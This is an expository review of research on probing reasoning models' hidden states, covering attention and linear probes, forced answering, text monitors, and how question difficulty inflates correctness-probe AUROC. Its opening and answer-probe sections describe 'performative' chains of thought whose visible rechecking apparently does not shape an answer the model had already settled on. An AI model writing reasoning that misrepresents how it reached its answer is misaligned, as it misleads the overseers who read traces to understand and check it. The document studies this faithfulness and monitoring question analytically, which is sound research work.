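# Reading a Reasoning Model's Answer from Its Hidden States Before It Is Written

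## Probes, forced answers and the question of what later reasoning does

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. This working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, often looks like a person thinking aloud. The model compares the options, arrives at one, writes "wait, let me check" and goes over them again. Researchers can train small classifiers, called probes, on the numbers inside the model as it writes, and a probe can sometimes pick out the eventual answer long before the text states it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, describe such a case from DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The question was what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability above 90% from the first step, and its confidence did not change while the model wrote that it needed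 to "recall" the term and went through all four options three times.

A probe that can read the answer before it is written doesn't by itself show that the rest of the trace has no effect on the answer. That conclusion takes several steps, and each needs its own evidence. If the answer was there from the start, the rechecking seems to be for show, which matters to anyone who reads traces to learn why a model answered as it did and to whoever pays for the extra text.

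### Hidden states and the probes that read them

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates in turn, each drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. A hidden state is the list for one token at one layer, and many papers call its entries activations. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A trace of 2,000 tokens from a model with 40 layers yields 80,000 hidden states, each typically a few thousand numbers long.

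Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed reading such states with the simplest classifier available. They worked on image classifiers, fitted a separate probe to each layer and left the network itself unchanged. They compared the probes to thermometers at many locations. For a yes/no label the formula is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

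where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds everything up, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. For a question with four options the probe computes one total per option, $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, and the softmax function turns the four totals into probabilities that sum to 1:

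$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}+e^{z_C}+e^{z_D}}$$

Totals of 2, 0, 0 and 0 give the leading option 71% and each of the others about 10%. Training means searching for the weights that make the true labels most probable across the training examples. For a linear probe, this search cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not the best overall.

A difference-of-means probe skips the search. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, introduced it for language models under the name mass-mean probing. The researcher averages the hidden states of all the "yes" examples, averages those of all the "no" examples, and subtracts:

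$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, score a new hidden state $h$ by its cosine similarity with $w$. The score ranks examples from most "no" to most "yes" but is not a probability. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) instead passes $w \cdot h$ through the sigmoid.

Each of these probes reads the hidden state of a single token. That state does carry context from earlier tokens, though *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that the context arrives there compressed and filtered. In a long trace the useful state may sit anywhere, and Boppana and colleagues got little better than chance from single-token linear probes on DeepSeek-R1. They turned to the attention probe, which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders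 Useful?*, had used as a baseline. It takes a weighted average over many tokens and learns the weighting:

$$a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot h_s}}, \qquad z = \sum_t a_t \,(v \cdot h_t)$$

Training sets $q$, which controls how much weight each token gets, and $v$, which controls the value it contributes. Suppose three tokens have $q \cdot h$ of 0, 0 and 3, and $v \cdot h$ of −1, 1 and 4. The third token gets 91% of the weight, so the weighted average is 3.6, compared with a plain average of 1.3. A four-option probe has one $v$ per option. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a version that adds the outputs of several pairs of $q$ and $v$.

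An attention probe takes in everything the model has written so far, so if the trace has already named an answer, the probe may be picking it up from there.

### Labels, held-out questions and scores

To train a probe to predict the model's final answer, researchers run the model on many questions, save its hidden states and label each trace with the option the model chose, whether or not it was correct. Boppana and colleagues also cut each training trace at random points so that the probe would work on traces of any length.

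A probe's score on its own training data means very little, because a linear probe on hidden states of 4,096 numbers can fit practically any yes/no labelling of 4,000 examples, including a random one. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe that overfits this way yields meaningless measurements. The remedy is to test on held-out data, which for reasoning traces has to come from different questions. Two sentences from the same trace share a label and much of their content, so training on one gives the probe information about the other. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, therefore kept every sentence of a held-out question out of training. Researchers also need a separate validation set for choosing the layer and the training settings, because picking the best of forty layers on the test set would inflate the result.

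Accuracy is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If 90% of a model's answers are right, a probe that always outputs "right" is 90% accurate but useless. Many papers instead report AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, if three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.2, five of the six positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

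AUROC depends only on order. Halving every probability leaves it unchanged, though a probe that formerly gave 90% now gives 45%. Calibration is the property that such a change destroys: among all the cases where the probe gives 90%, about 90% should turn out as predicted. Expected calibration error measures the shortfall. The researcher sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and actual accuracy, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin:

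$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Calibration matters most when someone wants to act on the probe's prediction, for instance by stopping the model once the predicted probability passes 95%.

### What a probe can predict

An answer probe predicts which option the model will finally give, while a correctness probe predicts only whether an answer is right. To build a correctness probe, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, cut reasoning traces at paragraphs with words such as "wait", "double-check" and "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, then found the intermediate answer in each piece and marked it right or wrong. Their probe has two layers, $p = \sigma(W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1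 h + b_1) + b_2)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it can pick up patterns that a single weighted sum would miss.

Scalena and colleagues chose another target, the status of the model's current best guess, which they label "no guess", "mid-guess" (a confident answer that the model will later drop) or "final guess".

These probes predict different things, so they can give different outputs for the same model even when all of them are working properly. If a model is firmly heading for option C when the right answer is A, a good answer probe would give C a high probability, a good correctness probe would give a low probability that the answer is right, and a probe of the kind Scalena and colleagues trained would output "final guess". High accuracy for one kind of probe therefore doesn't show that the others are accurate.

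### Forced answers and text monitors

Scalena and colleagues used labels from forced answering, which means cutting the trace at some point and making the model answer at once. The method predates current reasoning models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning samples after each sentence, asked for the answer and counted how often it matched the answer after the full text. They were looking for post-hoc reasoning, which a model produces after its conclusion is already certain. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) used the same test. To force an answer from a reasoning model, the researcher inserts the marker that ends the trace and then the opening of an answer. Boppana and colleagues opened the answer field so that the next token should be a letter, and rescaled the model's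 probabilities for A to D to sum to 1.

Scalena and colleagues turned this into labels as follows. Let $p_i$ be the model's confidence in its forced answer after sentence $i$, with $p_0$ the confidence before any reasoning and $p_n$ the confidence after all of it. They set a threshold halfway between the two:

$$\tau = p_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_n - p_0)$$

With $p_0$ at 0.3 and $p_n$ at 0.9, the threshold is 0.6. A sentence with $p_i$ at or below the threshold counts as "no guess". A sentence above it counts as "final guess" if the forced answer matches the answer after the full trace, and as "mid-guess" if it does not. The commitment boundary is the sentence after which the forced answer is the final one with stable high confidence, and it is located at the largest single jump in $p_i$.

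Forcing an answer intervenes in the model's reasoning as well as measuring it. The inserted words push the model to commit when it might have kept reasoning. The model also runs all its layers over those words, so it may work out part of the answer while processing them.

A text monitor is a second language model that sees only the question and the trace so far, and reports which answer, if any, the first model has settled on. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash and told it not to solve the question, not to treat the mention of an option as a preference, and to return "N/A" when in doubt. They call a trace performative when the probe or the forced answer gives the model's answer much earlier than the monitor does. The size of that gap depends partly on the prompt, since a monitor told to be cautious will name an answer later.

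### An invented example

The numbers below are made up to illustrate how the three methods can disagree. The question is which planet has the shortest day, and the options are (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Mars and (D) Saturn. The model writes 40 sentences and correctly answers B.

| Point in the trace | What the model has just written | Answer probe | Forced answer | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
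| Sentence 2 | "I should compare how fast each planet turns." | B 80%, D 12% | B 60%, D 25% | N/A |
| Sentence 18 | "Saturn takes about ten and a half hours, far less than Earth or Mars." | B 74%, D 20% | D 58%, B 36% | D |
| Sentence 30 | "Jupiter takes just under ten hours, so B. Wait, let me check Saturn again." | B 97%, D 1% | B 96%, D 2% | B |

The probe's top answer is B throughout. The forced answer starts at B, changes to D just after the passage praising Saturn's speed, and then returns to B. The monitor gives no answer at sentence 2, and the answer it gives at sentence 18 is one the model later drops.

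### Four claims about an early answer

People describe a case like this by saying that the model "already knew". That phrase can stand for any of four claims.

The weakest claim is that the answer is readable from the hidden states. Probes test this directly on held-out questions, and in the example the answer is readable at sentence 2. A good score shows that the hidden states contain enough information for the classifier to predict the answer, but not whether the model uses that information. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) warn in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a probe may be picking up only the candidate the model is about to write. To test whether the model uses the information, Cox and colleagues add a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden state, $h' = h + \alpha w$, and check whether the answer flips more often than after an equally large push in an unrelated direction.

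Forced answering tests a stronger claim, that the model would give this answer if stopped now. A probe can read an answer from the hidden states that the model would not give. At sentence 18, for example, the probe favours B, but the model would answer D if stopped. Dalton (2026) makes the same point about real traces in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, arguing that an answer can be decodable early even when the model's output currently favours a different one.

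Then there is the claim that nothing later will change the answer, which is what early commitment means. One forced answer cannot establish it. Dalton forces an answer at every step boundary and defines commitment as the earliest boundary from which all the forced answers are right:

$$k^* = \min\{k : A_j = 1 \text{ for every } j \ge k\}$$

Here $A_j$ is 1 if the forced answer at boundary $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise. In the example, the model would have answered B at sentence 2, but $k^*$ falls somewhere after sentence 18. Even this test covers only the text the model wrote in one run. Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so a second run from the same sentence might reach a different answer. Checking this would require restarting the model many times from that point.

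The strongest claim is that the later text does nothing. Researchers test this by cutting or corrupting that text. Lanham and colleagues put a mistake into one sentence and had the model continue from there. Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in the sentences after the commitment boundary and forced a new answer. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need that text intact to produce it. Scalena and colleagues caution that the text could still have other uses, such as adjusting the model's confidence or supporting a follow-up question. A check that finds no error also leaves the answer unchanged. The second look at Saturn after sentence 30 will seem to do nothing in every trace where the figure for Jupiter was right, so an experiment can show that such checks do nothing only if it includes traces where the figure was wrong.

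## Probes that predict whether an answer is correct

A reasoning model often tries several answers before settling on one, and a correctness probe can score each of them. If the score is already high when the model first writes the right answer, the checking that follows looks unnecessary, and a developer could stop the model there. This works only if the probe detects something about the current attempt. A probe can also predict correctness well by detecting how hard the question is, and much of the recent work on correctness probes tries to distinguish the two.

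### Scoring each answer in a trace

Zhang and colleagues split traces at words like "wait", which gave them many labelled answers from each trace. They merged any chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. Their probe took as input the last layer's hidden state at each chunk's last token, by which point the model has written the answer.

They ran this on six open models. Five were smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on text from R1 (the "R1-Distill" series, built on Llama and Qwen models), and the sixth was QwQ-32B from Alibaba's Qwen team. The questions came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), AIME (a harder American competition) and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic puzzles). They trained a separate probe for each combination of model and question set.

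Zhang and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.7 throughout, and above 0.9 for the 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model on AIME. However, their table lists 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama on KnowLogic, and the AIME figure comes from only 104 answers to 25 questions. For many pairings of model and dataset, the best probe had no middle layer, so a weighted sum of the hidden state was enough.

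Their expected calibration error runs from 0.01 to 0.05 on GSM8K and from 0.08 to 0.14 on AIME, and it reaches 0.13 for QwQ-32B on MATH. Their statement that it stays below 0.1 is therefore true for GSM8K but not for all the AIME and MATH results.

To see whether a probe works on questions unlike its training questions, they moved probes between sets. These are the AUROCs for the distilled Llama:

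| Probe trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes trained on GSM8K worked almost as well on MATH, and vice versa. On AIME, both kept some of their ability to rank answers by how likely they were to be correct, but their probabilities were unreliable. Calibration error rose to 0.25 for the GSM8K probe and 0.28 for the MATH probe, compared with 0.10 for a probe trained on AIME. A 90% threshold chosen on MATH would therefore correspond to a quite different accuracy on AIME. The GSM8K probe did little better than guessing on logic questions, partly because correctness is harder to predict on them, and even a probe trained on logic questions scored only 0.67.

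Zhang and colleagues then trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model that writes short solutions. On MATH it did much worse than the probe on the distilled Llama, even when both probes predicted only whether the final answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long traces strengthens the correctness signal. But a long trace also gives a probe more information, such as how often the model has changed its answer, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

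All of these readings come after the model has written the answer. To test whether correctness could be predicted in advance, the researchers took the hidden state at the end of each earlier paragraph and labelled it by whether the next answer was correct. For the distilled Llama on MATH, probe accuracy peaked at 79% at the answer itself. At 10% of the way to the answer it was 14 points lower, at 50% it was 10 points lower, and at 95% it was 5 points lower.

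This model got 77% of its MATH training answers right, so a probe that always predicted "right" would score about 77% on a similar mix. The trained probe beat that baseline only at the very end. Its AUROC also rose towards the answer, so there is some early signal, but the accuracies alone make that signal look stronger than it is.

### Stopping when the probe is confident

Since the probe on MATH was well calibrated, Zhang and colleagues used it to decide when to stop reasoning. They cut each of the distilled Llama's traces at the first answer whose predicted probability of being right passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model used about 24% fewer tokens and got 88.2% of the questions right, compared with 88.6% for full traces. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens and accuracy stayed at 88.6%.

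Stopping traces with the probe was more accurate than stopping every trace after a fixed number of answers. For about the same number of tokens, the fixed rule reached roughly 82.5% accuracy and the probe, at a threshold of 0.8, reached 87.4%. So some of the later reasoning was useful, and the probe saved tokens by cutting the traces where it wasn't.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is right but fail to use this information, and so think for too long. The experiment supports the claim that the information is in the hidden states, but it is less clear whether the model could have used it. The probe learned what a right answer looks like from thousands of labelled examples, and the experiment didn't test whether the model's later layers or later tokens have access to the same pattern.

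Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) raise two more doubts in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. MATH was public before the models were trained, so the probe may partly detect answers the model has memorised. The test also doesn't show what happens with traces that never finish. When Nwadike and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen on AIME 2025, 56.7% of the traces went over 10,000 tokens, the limit Zhang and colleagues set for their stopping test on the easier MATH.

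### Predictions from the first few tokens

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, looked for the signal much earlier in the model's output. He ran the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on 1,500 MATH problems, half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest. The model got 85.1% of the easy ones right and 32.1% of the hard ones. At ten points between token 4 and token 512, David took the last-layer states of the four most recent tokens, compressed them to at most 128 numbers and fitted a linear probe to predict whether the final answer would be right.

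The probe's AUROC was 0.84 after four tokens and stayed around 0.8 past token 100. A simpler baseline, which combined the length of the text so far with the model's uncertainty about the next token, reached at most 0.59.

The score fell later in the trace, which David attributes to a selection effect. Easy questions finish early, and only 566 of the 1,500 traces were still running at token 512, most of them on hard questions. Telling hard questions apart from one another is more difficult than telling them apart from easy ones. Accuracy stayed roughly constant within each difficulty group, so the fall came from the changing mix of questions rather than a weaker signal.

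However, at four tokens the AUROC was only 0.77 among easy questions and 0.72 among hard ones. The AUROC for both groups together was higher, at 0.84, partly because the probe could tell easy questions from hard ones.

*Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly before it has written anything. The probe, a small network, was tested on two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with three sets of mathematics questions, each balanced so that half the answers were right. From the hidden state of the last prompt token, it predicted success with 60% to 76.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. BERT, an older language model that was given only the text, got 53.5% to 69.1%. Among the sets with stronger signals, the gap was widest for Llama on olympiad problems (76.4% against 69.1%). It was narrowest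 for Mistral on Chinese school problems (67.1% against 65.5%).

Reading further into the solution improved the probe's accuracy on some datasets but not on others. For Llama on the olympiad problems, accuracy was 76.4% before the first token and 75.9% after the last. Afzal and colleagues took this as a hint that the model does part of the final computation early, and tested the idea by telling Llama to stop partway and answer. On the olympiad problems, the early answer matched the final one in only 21% of cases after 30% of the text, and in only 57% after 99%.

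Afzal and colleagues acknowledge that telling a chat model to stop is a crude way to get its answer, but the probe's accuracy stayed flat from start to finish on a set where the answer was far from fixed. That pattern would be unlikely if the probe were detecting an answer the model had already computed, whereas detecting how hard the question was would easily explain it. Before the first token, a probe can read only the question and how the model has processed it.

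### How difficulty alone can produce a high score

Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, getting the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A predictor that looks only at the question gives every attempt at the easy one a score of 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.1. It has no information about any particular attempt, but its AUROC is 0.90. AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher, with ties counting as half. There are 100 such pairs here. The predictor orders 81 correctly, because the right answer is to the easy question and the wrong one is to the hard question. In 18 pairs both answers are to the same question, so their scores tie. It gets the remaining pair wrong.

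Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes this as a formula:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. "Within" is the AUROC on those pairs and "between" is the AUROC on the rest. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.18, the within AUROC is exactly 0.5, and the between AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.99.

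When the model answers each question only once, as in David's experiment, no two answers are to the same question, so $\lambda$ is zero. The AUROC then compares only answers to different questions, and differences in difficulty alone could explain any value, however high.

Bulut measured how well a problem's difficulty predicts whether an answer is correct, using a public collection of 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. The predictor for each answer was how often the model's other attempts at the same problem were right. Most problems had only one other attempt. This predictor used neither the question nor the trace, and its AUROC was 0.873, higher than that of many published probes.

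Bulut then reconstructed David's probe on a different model, the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen, using 128 MATH problems with 256 attempts at each. After four tokens the pooled AUROC was 0.849, nearly the same as David's. Bulut next compared attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems that the model got both right and wrong often enough to compare. On this test the same probe scored 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it stayed at chance at all ten token positions tested, up to token 512.

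The reconstruction does not exactly repeat David's experiment. Even its pooled score dropped to 0.59 by token 16, while David's stayed near 0.8 for a hundred tokens. Bulut attributes the drop to a trace of the prompt that fades as the model writes, which would not explain why David's score stayed high.

Probes did find some information about the individual attempt. One trained after subtracting each problem's average hidden state reached 0.556 at token 32. Probes trained separately on each of the 22 problems found a strong signal in three, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92 after four tokens. In two of those three, the failed attempts were only a sixth to a quarter as long as the successful ones, because the model had answered with hardly any reasoning.

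This objection applies less to the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, since one trace often contains both right and wrong answers to the same question. But they report only pooled scores, so it is unknown how much of the result comes from telling right answers from wrong ones within a question. Bulut predicts that their reported gaps will shrink substantially once someone adds a question-only baseline and compares answers within a problem.

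### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, ran both controls on Ouro-RLTT, a small looped model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The main task was a set of artificial logic questions. Each has a few facts and rules, and the model must judge whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

In an earlier version of this work, the probe read the text up to the line marked "final answer". An audit found that 56% of the usable answers already stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. The new test used only the first 48 tokens and excluded answers that stated a conclusion within them. The hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens.

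Kirin then added measures of question difficulty to the baseline. On 1,164 new questions, the baseline combined those token probabilities with six facts about the question, including its length and the number of proof steps it needs. This baseline reached 0.681, and the hidden states alone reached 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). On the same questions, the gain was 0.153 when the baseline used only token probabilities.

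The probe did better on comparisons within a question. In 73 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question, it scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. This suggests that on this task the probe picked up something about the attempt itself.

The probe seems to have picked up on haste. In 78% of all the pairs in the second set, the model stated its wrong answer earlier in the text than its right one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly and only 52% of the others, which is close to guessing. Kirin checked this only after seeing the main result, but the pattern resembles what Bulut found on the two problems with very short failed attempts. The signal was also visible in the text, since a simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly.

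The advantage within a question has not yet appeared elsewhere:

| Model and task | Tokens read | AUROC across questions | AUROC within a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B, MATH (Bulut) | 4 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Ouro-RLTT, logic (Kirin) | 48 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, same logic questions (Kirin) | 32 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Ouro-RLTT, GSM8K (Kirin) | 96 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The 0.71 covers all 237 pairs from the second set of logic questions, including the 73 above. The intervals for the last two rows include 0.5, so Kirin treats them as unresolved. The model is right about 95% of the time on GSM8K, so few wrong answers were available there.

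### Different ways of being wrong

A correctness label treats all wrong answers alike, but a model can go wrong for very different reasons, such as running out of tokens. In a first version of the GSM8K test, Kirin allowed only 224 tokens per answer, and 60.6% of the answers counted as right. Many of the answers labeled wrong were only unfinished. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers the parser could read were right.

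The same thing may have happened in David's experiment, which stopped every trace at 512 tokens. Qwen3-8B got about 620 of the 1,500 problems wrong, based on the reported percentages, and 566 traces were unfinished at the limit. If most of those counted as wrong, the probe was largely predicting whether the model would finish in time. That could also be why Bulut's reconstruction behaved differently, since it used attempts with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

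Predicting whether a trace will finish is useful in itself, and Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) tried to do this in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*. They gave the distilled Qwen 7B 200 AIME problems, with up to 10,000 tokens for each. It finished 62% of them, and 90.3% of the finished answers were right, compared with 6.6% of the unfinished ones.

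A linear probe did best on layer 20 of 28, where the hidden state at token 150 gave an AUROC of 0.608 ± 0.080. The probe beat a baseline built from repetition and next-token uncertainty at eight of nine positions tested between tokens 50 and 300, by 0.035 on average (p = 0.063). The paper describes the signal as modest and too weak for stopping traces in practice.

Even 0.608 is probably too high. It is the best result among 28 layers on the same data, and Oladri and colleagues replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value. Their baseline also left out problem difficulty. AIME problems tend to get harder from number 1 to number 15. Based on counts from an earlier run on the same 200 problems, a rule predicting that the model would not finish problems 11 to 15 would have scored about 0.66.

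Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, sorted finished but wrong traces into types. They took hard mathematics problems that Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had got wrong, and restarted the model many times from different steps of each trace. Let $V_t$ be the chance that a restart from step $t$ reaches the right answer, and let

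$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

be the best chance at that step or any later one. If $V_t^*$ is at or below 0.1 from the very beginning, the problem is beyond the model. If it stays above 0.1 to the end, the trace is a near miss, and another attempt could well succeed. In the remaining traces it drops to 0.1 or below partway through, for instance when the model makes a sign error and builds on it. Subhnil and colleagues call the step where this happens the pit.

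Their correctness probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 at both model sizes. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks or backtracks, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's lead was real but smaller than the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set in advance.

With a 50% cutoff, the probe on the larger model classified 81% of the traces with a pit and 47% of the near misses as correct. If such a probe is used to stop a model early, stopping after a pit loses little accuracy, because further writing rarely helps, but the user gets a wrong answer with a high estimated probability of being right.

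The order of these miss rates depends on the probe as well as the hidden states. A second probe on the same states, trained on restart success rates and with several other training differences, ranked the two types in the opposite order. The original probe scored a trace with a pit above a near miss 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the second.

Neither kind of probe could find the pit. The median pit comes 70% to 75% of the way through the trace, so the researchers compared their probes with a rule that always picks a fixed fraction of the trace's length. At the smaller size, a probe trained to locate the pit failed to beat this rule in all ten runs. The labels may be too noisy for a fair test, because each comes from only 4 to 16 restarts per step. For about half of the traces, the researchers had also stored a hidden state from before the final step.

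### A small model trained from scratch

With public benchmarks and large models, it's hard to rule out memorised answers or to know exactly when a line of reasoning goes wrong. To avoid both problems, Nwadike and colleagues trained their own 3-million-parameter model on a number puzzle. The model must combine six numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. If it starts with 10 × 50 = 500, it can subtract 75 and finish. Other moves can use up numbers it needs, and then it has to go back. Each intermediate state is labelled by whether the target is still within reach. The labels may not be perfect, because Nwadike and colleagues give the state after 6 × 75 = 450 as a dead end, but the model could still reach 425 by making 50 ÷ 10 × 3 + 10 = 25 and subtracting it from 450.

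Nwadike and colleagues trained linear probes on hidden states from many positions and every part of the model. They used 115,367 traces and held out 16,114 of these for testing. From early in the trace, the probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct. Their AUROC dipped slightly, then rose to about 0.94 by the end. This rise remained when the analysis included only traces with at most eight steps back.

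Memorised benchmark answers can't explain this result, but differences in puzzle difficulty might partly explain it, because the AUROC pools attempts at different puzzles. The AUROC of 0.94 at the end of the trace is also less impressive than it looks, since by then the trace usually shows whether the model has reached the target number.

They then tested whether the model uses this information by pushing its hidden states in the direction associated with correct answers. Nothing they tried gave a consistent improvement. In their tests on attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, the best settings corrected 5 of 256 answers but made 3 or 4 others wrong. Repeated pushes mostly made the results worse.

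*Do Large Language Models Already Know the Answer Before They Finish Thinking?* reports a better result for larger reasoning models. Its probe scored the correctness of each step, and the score jumped sharply when the answer stopped changing. A method that used a probe to choose when and how to edit the hidden states matched or beat the alternatives on six mathematics benchmarks, and reversing the edit made performance collapse.

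## Probes that predict which answer the model will give

A correctness probe can score well just by detecting how hard a question is, but difficulty doesn't help an answer probe choose between B and C. However, if a model nearly always gets a certain kind of question right, the question alone largely determines the model's answer, and an answer probe can predict it regardless of what the trace contains. Boppana and colleagues compared an attention probe with forced answering and a text monitor on the same traces, using one set of questions where predicting from the question alone should work well and another where it should work badly.

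### Three methods on the same traces

The experiments used two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that usually take several steps to solve. Every question has four options.

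The researchers split each trace into paragraphs and had each method predict the final answer from the text or hidden states up to that point. A prediction counted as accurate if it matched the model's final choice. They trained one attention probe per layer on MMLU traces, tested the probes on 528 held-out MMLU questions, and then applied them unchanged to 157 GPQA questions. Extra training on 19 GPQA questions made almost no difference.

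### Why a single token was not enough

Cutting the training traces at random points forces the probe to use whatever clues an unfinished trace contains. In a complete trace, the best clue is in the last few lines, where the model states its answer. A probe trained only on complete traces could rely entirely on those lines and would then have no basis for predicting the answer near the start.

On R1's MMLU traces, the best attention probe matched the final answer 88.0% of the time, averaged over all token positions. That average includes the end of the trace, where the answer is already in the text, but the probe is still unlikely to have worked only late in the trace. Chance on this set was about 28%, so even if the probe had been perfect everywhere else, it could have been at chance for no more than a sixth of the positions (1/6 × 28% + 5/6 × 100% = 88%).

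A linear probe on single tokens reached only 31.9%. It did slightly better than chance in the later layers and towards the end of the trace. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't carry its eventual answer in every token's hidden state. The information is at particular tokens, which a probe reading one token at an arbitrary position will usually miss. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose single-token probes worked well but read only tokens where the model had just written an answer.

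The linear probe may also have been at a disadvantage because Boppana and colleagues trained it with the settings that worked best for the attention probe. In their search, the attention probe scored from 25% to 88% depending on the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. A linear probe with its own search might have done better, though probably not by 56 points.

A smaller experiment on Google's chat model Gemma-3 27B also found little in single tokens until near the end of the trace. It used 500 questions with two options each, and the traces averaged 260 tokens. Linear probes were trained on each of the last 100 tokens to predict the correct option rather than the one the model chose. Their accuracy stayed close to 50% until about 40 tokens from the end and approached the model's own accuracy only in the last 10. The model may work out its answer at the very end, or, as the attention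 probe results suggest, the information may be there earlier but spread over tokens that no single-position probe could combine. Gemma and R1 are very different models, so the two experiments can't settle which explanation is right.

As a control, Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random labels. It scored 28.2%, and they take this as evidence that the real probe decodes information already in the hidden states rather than working out the answer itself. This is weak evidence for their claim, because no probe trained on random labels could predict real answers to new questions, however much computation it could do. The control does rule out a flaw in the test that would let any probe score well.

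### What the comparison found

On MMLU, both the probe and the forced answer matched the model's final choice with high accuracy from the start of the trace. The monitor was much less accurate at first but caught up as the model wrote more. For both R1 and GPT-OSS, the best probes beat chance even on tokens of the question, before the model had written anything.

On GPQA, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually at similar rates. For R1, however, at least one of the probe and the forced answer did better than chance from the start. Both were wrong in 40% of cases, so at least one already gave the final answer in the other 60%. If each had been right only 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, at least one would have been right in at most 50% of cases.

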